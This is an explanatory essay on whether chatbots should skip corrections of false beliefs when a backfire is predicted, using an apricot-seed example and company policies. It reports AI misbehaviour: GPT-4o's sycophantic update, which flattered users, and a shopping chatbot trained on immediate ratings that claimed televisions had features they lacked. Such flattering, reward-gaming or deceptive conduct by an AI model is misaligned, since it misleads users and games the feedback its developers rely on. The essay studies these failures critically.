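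Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

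The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update also combined several changes, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A chatbot trained on backfire flags could also go wrong without openly agreeing with anyone. It might learn to make corrections so vague that raters never flag them. Readers often miss indirect corrections, so much of the benefit would be lost.

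### Labels that require less guesswork

Raters can describe what a correction contains instead of forecasting its effect. They can check whether the apricot reply is accurate, whether it clearly rejects the claim and whether it orders the user about. People can label such features consistently. For *Pushback in a Haystack*, pairs of native speakers marked phrases such as explicit refutations and praise in five languages, agreeing with kappas of 0.80 to 0.89. Outside English, they started from a lead annotator's suggested labels, which may have raised their agreement. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the human labels somewhat less (0.67 to 0.78), but well enough to do much of the labeling.

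Developers would still need experiments to decide which features to reward, since even explicit refutation didn't work reliably in every language. A chatbot can also learn to include a feature without serving its purpose, for example by adding "this is false" at the end of a long, encouraging reply.

Pooling forecasts from many raters would also help. Suppose it reduced the false-alarm rate from 30% to 5% and still caught 60% of backfires. With a base rate of 2%, about 20% of flags would then be right, five times the earlier share, but the chatbot would still withhold about four harmless corrections for every harmful one.

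Language models can make forecasts far more cheaply. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In unseen studies, the stronger model predicted the distribution of people's answers 26% more closely than before training and 13% more closely than GPT-4o. But realistic answers don't guarantee accurate forecasts of a message's effect.

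Kolluri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models got the direction of significant effects wrong 10–32% of the time. If a model wrongly predicted backfire for 10% of the 980 harmless corrections in the first example, it would raise 98 false alarms, compared with only 20 real backfires. Newer models forecast effects much more accurately, but developers would still need to keep testing the replies that a forecasting model scores highest, because training favors replies that the model overrates.

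Randomised trials come closest to the outcome that matters because they measure belief directly. But they are expensive, and they produce averages for groups of people rather than a label for each conversation. A trial needs nearly 1,600 people per reply to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two replies. A developer could afford this for a few general styles of correction but not for thousands of individual replies.

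Training on measured persuasion is risky too, because it rewards whatever changes people's minds. The plain apricot reply might work even better if it claimed that a single seed is usually fatal, or invented a patient who had died. Rewarding only movement towards the truth doesn't solve this, since both lies would reduce belief in a false cure. A developer would have to check accuracy separately and reject dishonest replies however well they worked. Honest replies can also manipulate people, such as by playing on a cancer patient's fear, and a fact-check wouldn't catch that.

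### Feedback after the consequences

Raters could also wait to see the outcome before judging. Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that gave shopping advice. In one version of the training, simulated customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In the other, called hindsight simulation, they first found out whether the product they had chosen met their needs. The simulated outcome depended on the product, not on how the chatbot had described it, so raising false hopes did not earn the chatbot a better rating.

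During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the benefit to customers fell. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had a very high screen resolution (8K) when they didn't. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 real people.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
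| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who saw only the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

Hindsight is harder to simulate for corrections. A product list shows whether a television has the right resolution, but nothing comparable shows whether a corrected user will stop eating apricot seeds. The simulation therefore has to rely on the kind of forecast that hindsight was supposed to replace. If that forecast is that corrected users always resist, staying silent will seem like the better choice. Hindsight would still make raters consider the harm of silence, because they would see what happened to users who went on eating the seeds.

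Real outcomes would be better evidence, but they can take a long time to appear. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study pointed out that telling someone "you're doing fine" might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

### When raters are the best evidence available

Developers can't run experiments on every reply that matters. Randomly withholding help from suicidal users would be indefensible, and any one kind of crisis may be too rare to study quickly. Experienced clinicians at least know which replies their profession considers dangerous.

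OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians about how ChatGPT should respond to users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time.

How much better 74% agreement is than chance depends on how often the clinicians approved of a reply. If each clinician approves of half the replies, chance alone produces 50% agreement, and 74% is about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If each approves of 80%, chance produces 68% agreement, and 74% is only about a fifth of the way. OpenAI itself describes the reliability as fair.

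This kind of advice can improve how a chatbot corrects people without teaching it to stay silent. One of OpenAI's sample replies is to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It acknowledges that the user is frightened, then states that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", and then gives exercises for calming down. The reply is gentle, but it corrects the user as plainly as the plain apricot reply does.

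Human judgment also came closer than the measurements to catching the GPT-4o problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users liked it. OpenAI later concluded that it should have listened to the testers more, and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements are good. A rater's unease about a correction could likewise be a good reason to examine it more closely.

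OpenAI's clinicians judged whether replies followed good practice; they did not make forecasts that anyone later checked. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians judged who was at risk of suicide only marginally better than chance. A clinician can reliably notice that a chatbot failed to mention a crisis line but be unable to predict how a particular user will react to being told that they are wrong.

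## How an AI should weigh expected backfire when correcting a user

Developers can't wait for better forecasts before deciding how a chatbot should answer a false claim. The rater who chose silence in the apricot case thought that the user "will only dig in", but the case for silence needs more than that. Spelled out, it runs:

1. This user will believe in apricot seeds more firmly after a correction than without one.
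2. The chatbot can tell that this will happen.
3. The harm from a backfire outweighs the chance that the correction works.
4. No other wording would avoid the backfire.
5. Saying nothing respects the user.

### Testing the argument

Given the evidence, a correction is unlikely to strengthen any given user's false belief, though some individuals may be exceptions. Factual corrections rarely backfire on average, and arguing with an AI weakened belief even among people who called their conspiracy theory very or extremely important. Backfire would be a more reasonable worry if the chatbot mentioned that a politician the user dislikes advises against the seeds.

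Nobody has shown that a person or a language model can pick out the individuals whose belief a correction will strengthen. A chatbot often knows more about the user than a rater does, since it may have past conversations, but that hasn't been shown to be enough. The best models forecast average effects well, but predicting how one person will respond is a different skill. An angry message from the user is also weak evidence of backfire, because people can argue against a view and still move towards it.

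The reason people expect a correction to backfire often suggests a wording that would avoid it. If the user hates being told what to do, the chatbot can avoid giving orders. If the user distrusts doctors, it can leave out appeals to medical authority and explain how the seeds release cyanide. Rewording can't help if the fact itself threatens the user. Even then, a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can ask what the user has heard about the seeds and respond to that.

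The claim about respect is partly right. People who ask for a shopping list haven't asked for a lecture, and adults are entitled to make bad decisions about food. But users can't choose to ignore a warning they never received. An AI that stays silent is also acting on a prediction about the user's character that the user has no chance to dispute.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, such as that they will probably regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't act as if the user had already made the choice it expects them to make. A chatbot that skips a correction because the user would probably reject it makes the same mistake,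 although the passage doesn't discuss backfire.

### When silence is the better bet

That leaves the claim that the harm outweighs the chance of success, which depends on the numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that a correction works and $V$ the value of its working. Let $q$ be the chance that it backfires and $C$ the cost if it does. Both $V$ and $C$ are differences from what would happen if the chatbot said nothing, so a correction that changes nothing counts as zero. Correcting the user is the better bet if

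$$pV > qC$$

which is the same as $q < pV/C$.

Suppose a correction has a 30% chance of success, a success does 1 unit of good, and a backfire does 2 units of harm. Then $pV/C = 0.3 \times 1/2 = 0.15$, so staying silent is better only if the chance of backfire exceeds 15%. If the chance is 5%, the correction has an expected value of $0.3 - 0.1 = +0.2$. If it is 25%, the expected value is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$.

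These numbers favor silence, since they assume that the correction usually fails and that a backfire does twice as much harm as a success does good. Even so, a rater's flag might not justify silence, because only about 4% of flagged corrections backfired in the earlier invented example. With the same raters, about 8% of all corrections would have to backfire for a flagged correction to have a 15% chance of backfiring.

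The threshold moves a great deal as the other numbers change.

| Situation | Chance of success | Value of success | Cost of backfire | Silence wins if the chance of backfire exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 1 | 2 | 15% |
| Correction less likely to work | 10% | 1 | 2 | 5% |
| Success and backfire both matter five times as much | 30% | 5 | 10 | 15% |
| Only success matters five times as much | 30% | 5 | 2 | 75% |
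| Success matters very little | 30% | 0.1 | 2 | 1.5% |

The stakes affect whether to speak up through the ratio between the value of success and the harm of a backfire, so high stakes don't favour a correction if they raise both equally. The apricot user is about to buy the seeds, so a successful correction could prevent a poisoning, while a backfire would strengthen a belief that the user is already acting on. That resembles the row with a threshold of 75%, which the chance of backfire can't reach because a 30% chance of success leaves at most 70%. The ratio could be less favourable for someone who mentions the claim as a curiosity and doesn't plan to eat any seeds, because a success would prevent little harm, while a backfire might start a dangerous habit. But people with such a casual interest have little reason to defend the claim.

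The cost of leaving the error in place is easy to count twice. The value of success already includes the harm that a successful correction would prevent. Silence can do further damage, though. A chatbot that lists apricot seeds between the almonds and the oats may seem to approve of them, and the user may feel betrayed on learning that it could have warned them. If this extra cost is $S$, correcting is the better bet when

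$$pV + S > qC$$

With $S$ = 0.2, the threshold in the original example rises from 15% to 25%.

A correction may also make the user leave and miss later help. If it makes the user 5 percentage points more likely to leave, and losing the user counts as a harm of 2, the correction's expected value falls by 0.1 and the threshold falls from 25% to 20%. Nobody has measured how often corrections drive people away from a chatbot in ordinary use, so the 5-point figure is the least certain number in the calculation.

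Nobody can observe $p$ and $q$ directly either, but the average effect is enough to decide whether to correct if every point of belief matters equally. Suppose again that a correction lowers belief by 2 points in 70 readers and raises it by 1 point in the other 30. The falls total 140 points and the rises 30, so silence would be better only if a one-point rise did nearly five times as much harm as a one-point fall did good.

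### Whether to say it, how to word it and how often

A forecast of backfire could affect whether an AI states the truth, how it words it, and how often it repeats it. How strong the forecast needs to be depends on what happens if it is wrong.

If a chatbot withholds a correction because it wrongly expects a backfire, the user keeps a dangerous belief and nobody discovers the mistake. A developer should therefore want good evidence that forecasts are accurate before letting them decide whether the chatbot corrects a user. A record of correctly identifying backfires among similar users would be such evidence, but no forecaster has one.

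A hunch that the user will resent a correction is a good enough reason to change its wording. The chatbot can drop an order, cut a joke, shorten an explanation or cite a source that the user is more likely to trust. If it leaves out "you must" and the user wouldn't have minded, the reply has lost almost nothing. But a hunch isn't a good enough reason to make the danger sound doubtful or put the verdict as late as the fourth paragraph, because readers often miss indirect corrections.

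A chatbot can also reasonably rely on a weak forecast when deciding whether to repeat a correction. Once a user has read that apricot seeds don't cure cancer, saying it again adds little. If a repeat has a 5% chance of success and the other numbers are the same as in the original example, staying silent is better when the chance of backfire exceeds 2.5%. The chatbot should return to the subject if something changes, for example if the user asks how many seeds are safe for a child, or defends the belief with an argument the chatbot hasn't answered. In the conspiracy experiments, several rounds of argument worked well, but the participants had signed up for a conversation about their beliefs.

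A good first reply to the apricot user might be:

> Apricot seeds don't cure cancer, and they can cause cyanide poisoning. Eating more than three small raw ones in one serving can put an adult over the safe level. I've left them off the list below, but I can suggest another kind of seed if you'd like one.

The reply opens with the verdict, where someone skimming for the shopping list will see it. It gives a reason and a number that the user can check, without praising the idea or scolding the user. It also includes a note that the list leaves out the seeds. Users can still add them, but they will know about the cyanide.

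The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives an even shorter example. A user on a video call is working beneath scaffolding that looks ready to fall, and the recommended reply is "The scaffolding above you looks unsteady. Please be careful."

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since that version, and in October 2026 reorganised it around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Three of the values bear directly on corrections. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require the model to tell the truth about its knowledge, its actions and how certain it is. Supporting human agency means helping people understand their options and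 make their own choices. Care means paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms.

Users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want this just because it thinks they would like to hear it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) gives the broader rule that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

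OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also says a model can adjust its tone to unspoken cues, but only an explicit instruction can change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The piece predates the rewrite by seven months, but according to Mowshowitz, the new version keeps both kinds of default. A guess that the user is touchy is therefore a reason to change the tone of a correction, but not to omit the correction.

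OpenAI wants its models to be polite without telling white lies that flatter users against their own interests. The 2025 version gives the example of a user who cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. Answering "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks the rule. The recommended reply is to sympathize, say that nobody can predict her reaction, and offer to talk about rebuilding trust.

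The 2025 version also counted some omissions as lies. By default, the model was not supposed to deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". By that standard, leaving out the cyanide would be a lie of omission, even if the aim was to be kind.

In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model, Claude, to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the ...". In announcing the document, Anthropic says it holds Claude to high standards of honesty and wants it to reason with nuance when values conflict. A third-party summary, also called *Claude’s Constitution*, lists the parts of honesty as being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to avoid controversy. The softened apricot reply, which says many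 doctors "would question" the cancer claim, is a fair example of epistemic cowardice.

The constitution justifies these standards partly by Claude's position and influence on society, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A widely used chatbot that habitually keeps quiet about apricot seeds could mislead everyone who asks for a similar list, rather than the one friend a person would mislead.

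These documents set out how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model, or a reader, what to do in difficult cases.

### Delusions and acute distress

Correcting someone who believes that newsreaders can hear their thoughts differs from correcting someone who picked up a health myth from a seller, because evidence seldom shifts a delusion and arguing could drive away a person who needs help. If a correction has a 2% chance of success and the other numbers from the original example stay the same, the expected harm of arguing exceeds the expected benefit once the chance of backfire is above 1%. The usual advice for helping someone with delusions is to respond to the fear behind the belief,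 without arguing or playing along.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI similarly wanted the model to acknowledge what the user feels without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief. If a user calmly says that newscasters can read their thoughts, OpenAI recommends that the model suggest that minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences, then ask whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. If the user is distressed, OpenAI considers that reply inadequate and prefers one in which the model says that stress can cause such experiences, suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and gives a crisis line in case the user feels unsafe.

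On the same day in October 2025, OpenAI published the more direct sample reply, which tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal their thoughts. The two examples differ on whether to deny a delusion outright. Platformer, a technology newsletter, also reports little agreement about what AI developers should do when users express thoughts of self-harm. Neither of OpenAI's examples endorses the delusion, and a chatbot shouldn't either. It can say once that it doesn't think newsreaders can hear thoughts, then stop debating and help with the fear.

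Acute distress is often a reason to delay a correction. An AI can wait to correct a suicidal user who gets a date wrong or misquotes a law, but it should respond right away to a false belief that adds to the danger. When a user writes that everyone might be better off without them, the 2025 guidance is to treat this as a possible sign of suicide risk and to convey that the user isn't alone and that people care. In another example, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants to fly to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". The guidance recommends that the AI gently point out the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision, even though the user doesn't want to hear it, and encourage the user to rest and talk to someone, rather than look up flights for them.

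These examples are one company's policy and don't replace clinical guidelines. They also don't justify staying silent about apricot seeds, because that user is misinformed rather than delusional and could well change their mind.

### Beliefs tied to identity

Many beliefs about religion, politics and ways of living are partly factual and partly about values. A user might say that natural medicine gives them a sense of control, that drug companies care only about profit, and that apricot seeds cure cancer. The chatbot only needs to correct the claim about apricot seeds. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec similarly allows the model to explain that a theory or practice has no factual support, but not to "offer blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user".

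That distinction also makes backfire less important. Someone who wants the user to know the evidence has partly succeeded once the user has read and understood it, even if the user's mind doesn't change.

Language models may already be too agreeable on personal subjects. In research quoted by Willison, Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. Teaching a model to expect backfire whenever someone's identity is involved would make it even more agreeable.

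### Users who ask not to be corrected

If the user writes, "Just do the list. I don't want to discuss the seeds," that is much better evidence than a forecast, because the user has said what they want. It also fits OpenAI's rule that only explicit instructions can change the default on truthfulness.

The chatbot can respect the request if the user has already read the warning. Otherwise, the user has turned down information without knowing what it is, and one sentence about cyanide would let them make an informed choice. The chatbot can then drop the subject. The 2025 version of the Spec also told models to try to prevent imminent physical harm, a rule users couldn't switch off. A bowl of the seeds in front of the user would be an imminent danger, but it is debatable whether seeds on next week's shopping list are.

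A request for silence doesn't permit the chatbot to call the seeds healthy. It also lapses if the user later asks whether they work.

### Errors that don't matter to the task

Most mistakes in conversation are harmless. If someone asking for a popcorn recipe gets the year of a film wrong, a correction would almost certainly succeed but do little good. Suppose it has a 90% chance of success and a value of 0.01 if it succeeds, while the harm from interrupting, in lost time and patience, is 0.02. The expected benefit is only 0.009, so it is better not to correct the mistake, even with no chance of backfire.

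Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* addresses a similar trade-off. It proposes that developers tell the model to be "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". Models would point out overlooked considerations more often than they do now, while taking care not to be annoying or push an agenda.

OpenAI set a fairly high bar for interruptions in 2025. If a user on a video call walks away from food on a lit stove, the model should say nothing at first and speak up when black smoke rises from the pan. A chatbot could treat factual errors the same way, ignoring the error in the film's date unless the user is about to print it on a poster. It would correct the apricot claim immediately, because the user is already acting on it.

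### Should predicted reactions matter at all?

Some people will object that this gives too little weight to consequences, since what matters to them is whether the user eats the seeds. If trials identified a group of users in which plain corrections led more people to eat the seeds, a developer who kept sending those corrections would be causing poisonings for the sake of a principle. Doctors already consider the patient's reaction when deciding when and how to give bad news, so it would be odd to forbid a chatbot to do the same.

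Others think that honesty shouldn't depend on predicted reactions. The user will eat the seeds, so they have a claim to know what the seeds contain, whatever they do with the information. If honesty depended on forecasts, a model would also give the facts only to people who seem reasonable. It might decide that someone is stubborn because of their politics, education or spelling, and the people it misjudged would never know what it had kept from them.

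Hiding dangers from users who might react badly would harm other users too. If a chatbot always mentions serious dangers, someone who gets a shopping list without a warning can take some comfort from that. Once it starts withholding warnings from some people, nobody can rely on a list without one, including people who would have welcomed a warning. So even someone who cares only about outcomes should hesitate to judge each reply separately.

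The two views now rarely differ on what a chatbot should say, because nobody can predict backfire well enough to expect silence about a serious error to turn out better than correcting it. They would differ more often if predictions became reliable. Even then, a chatbot could say, "I don't think apricot seeds are safe or that they treat cancer. Would you like to know why?" The user would know that the chatbot disagrees and could decide whether to hear the reasons.
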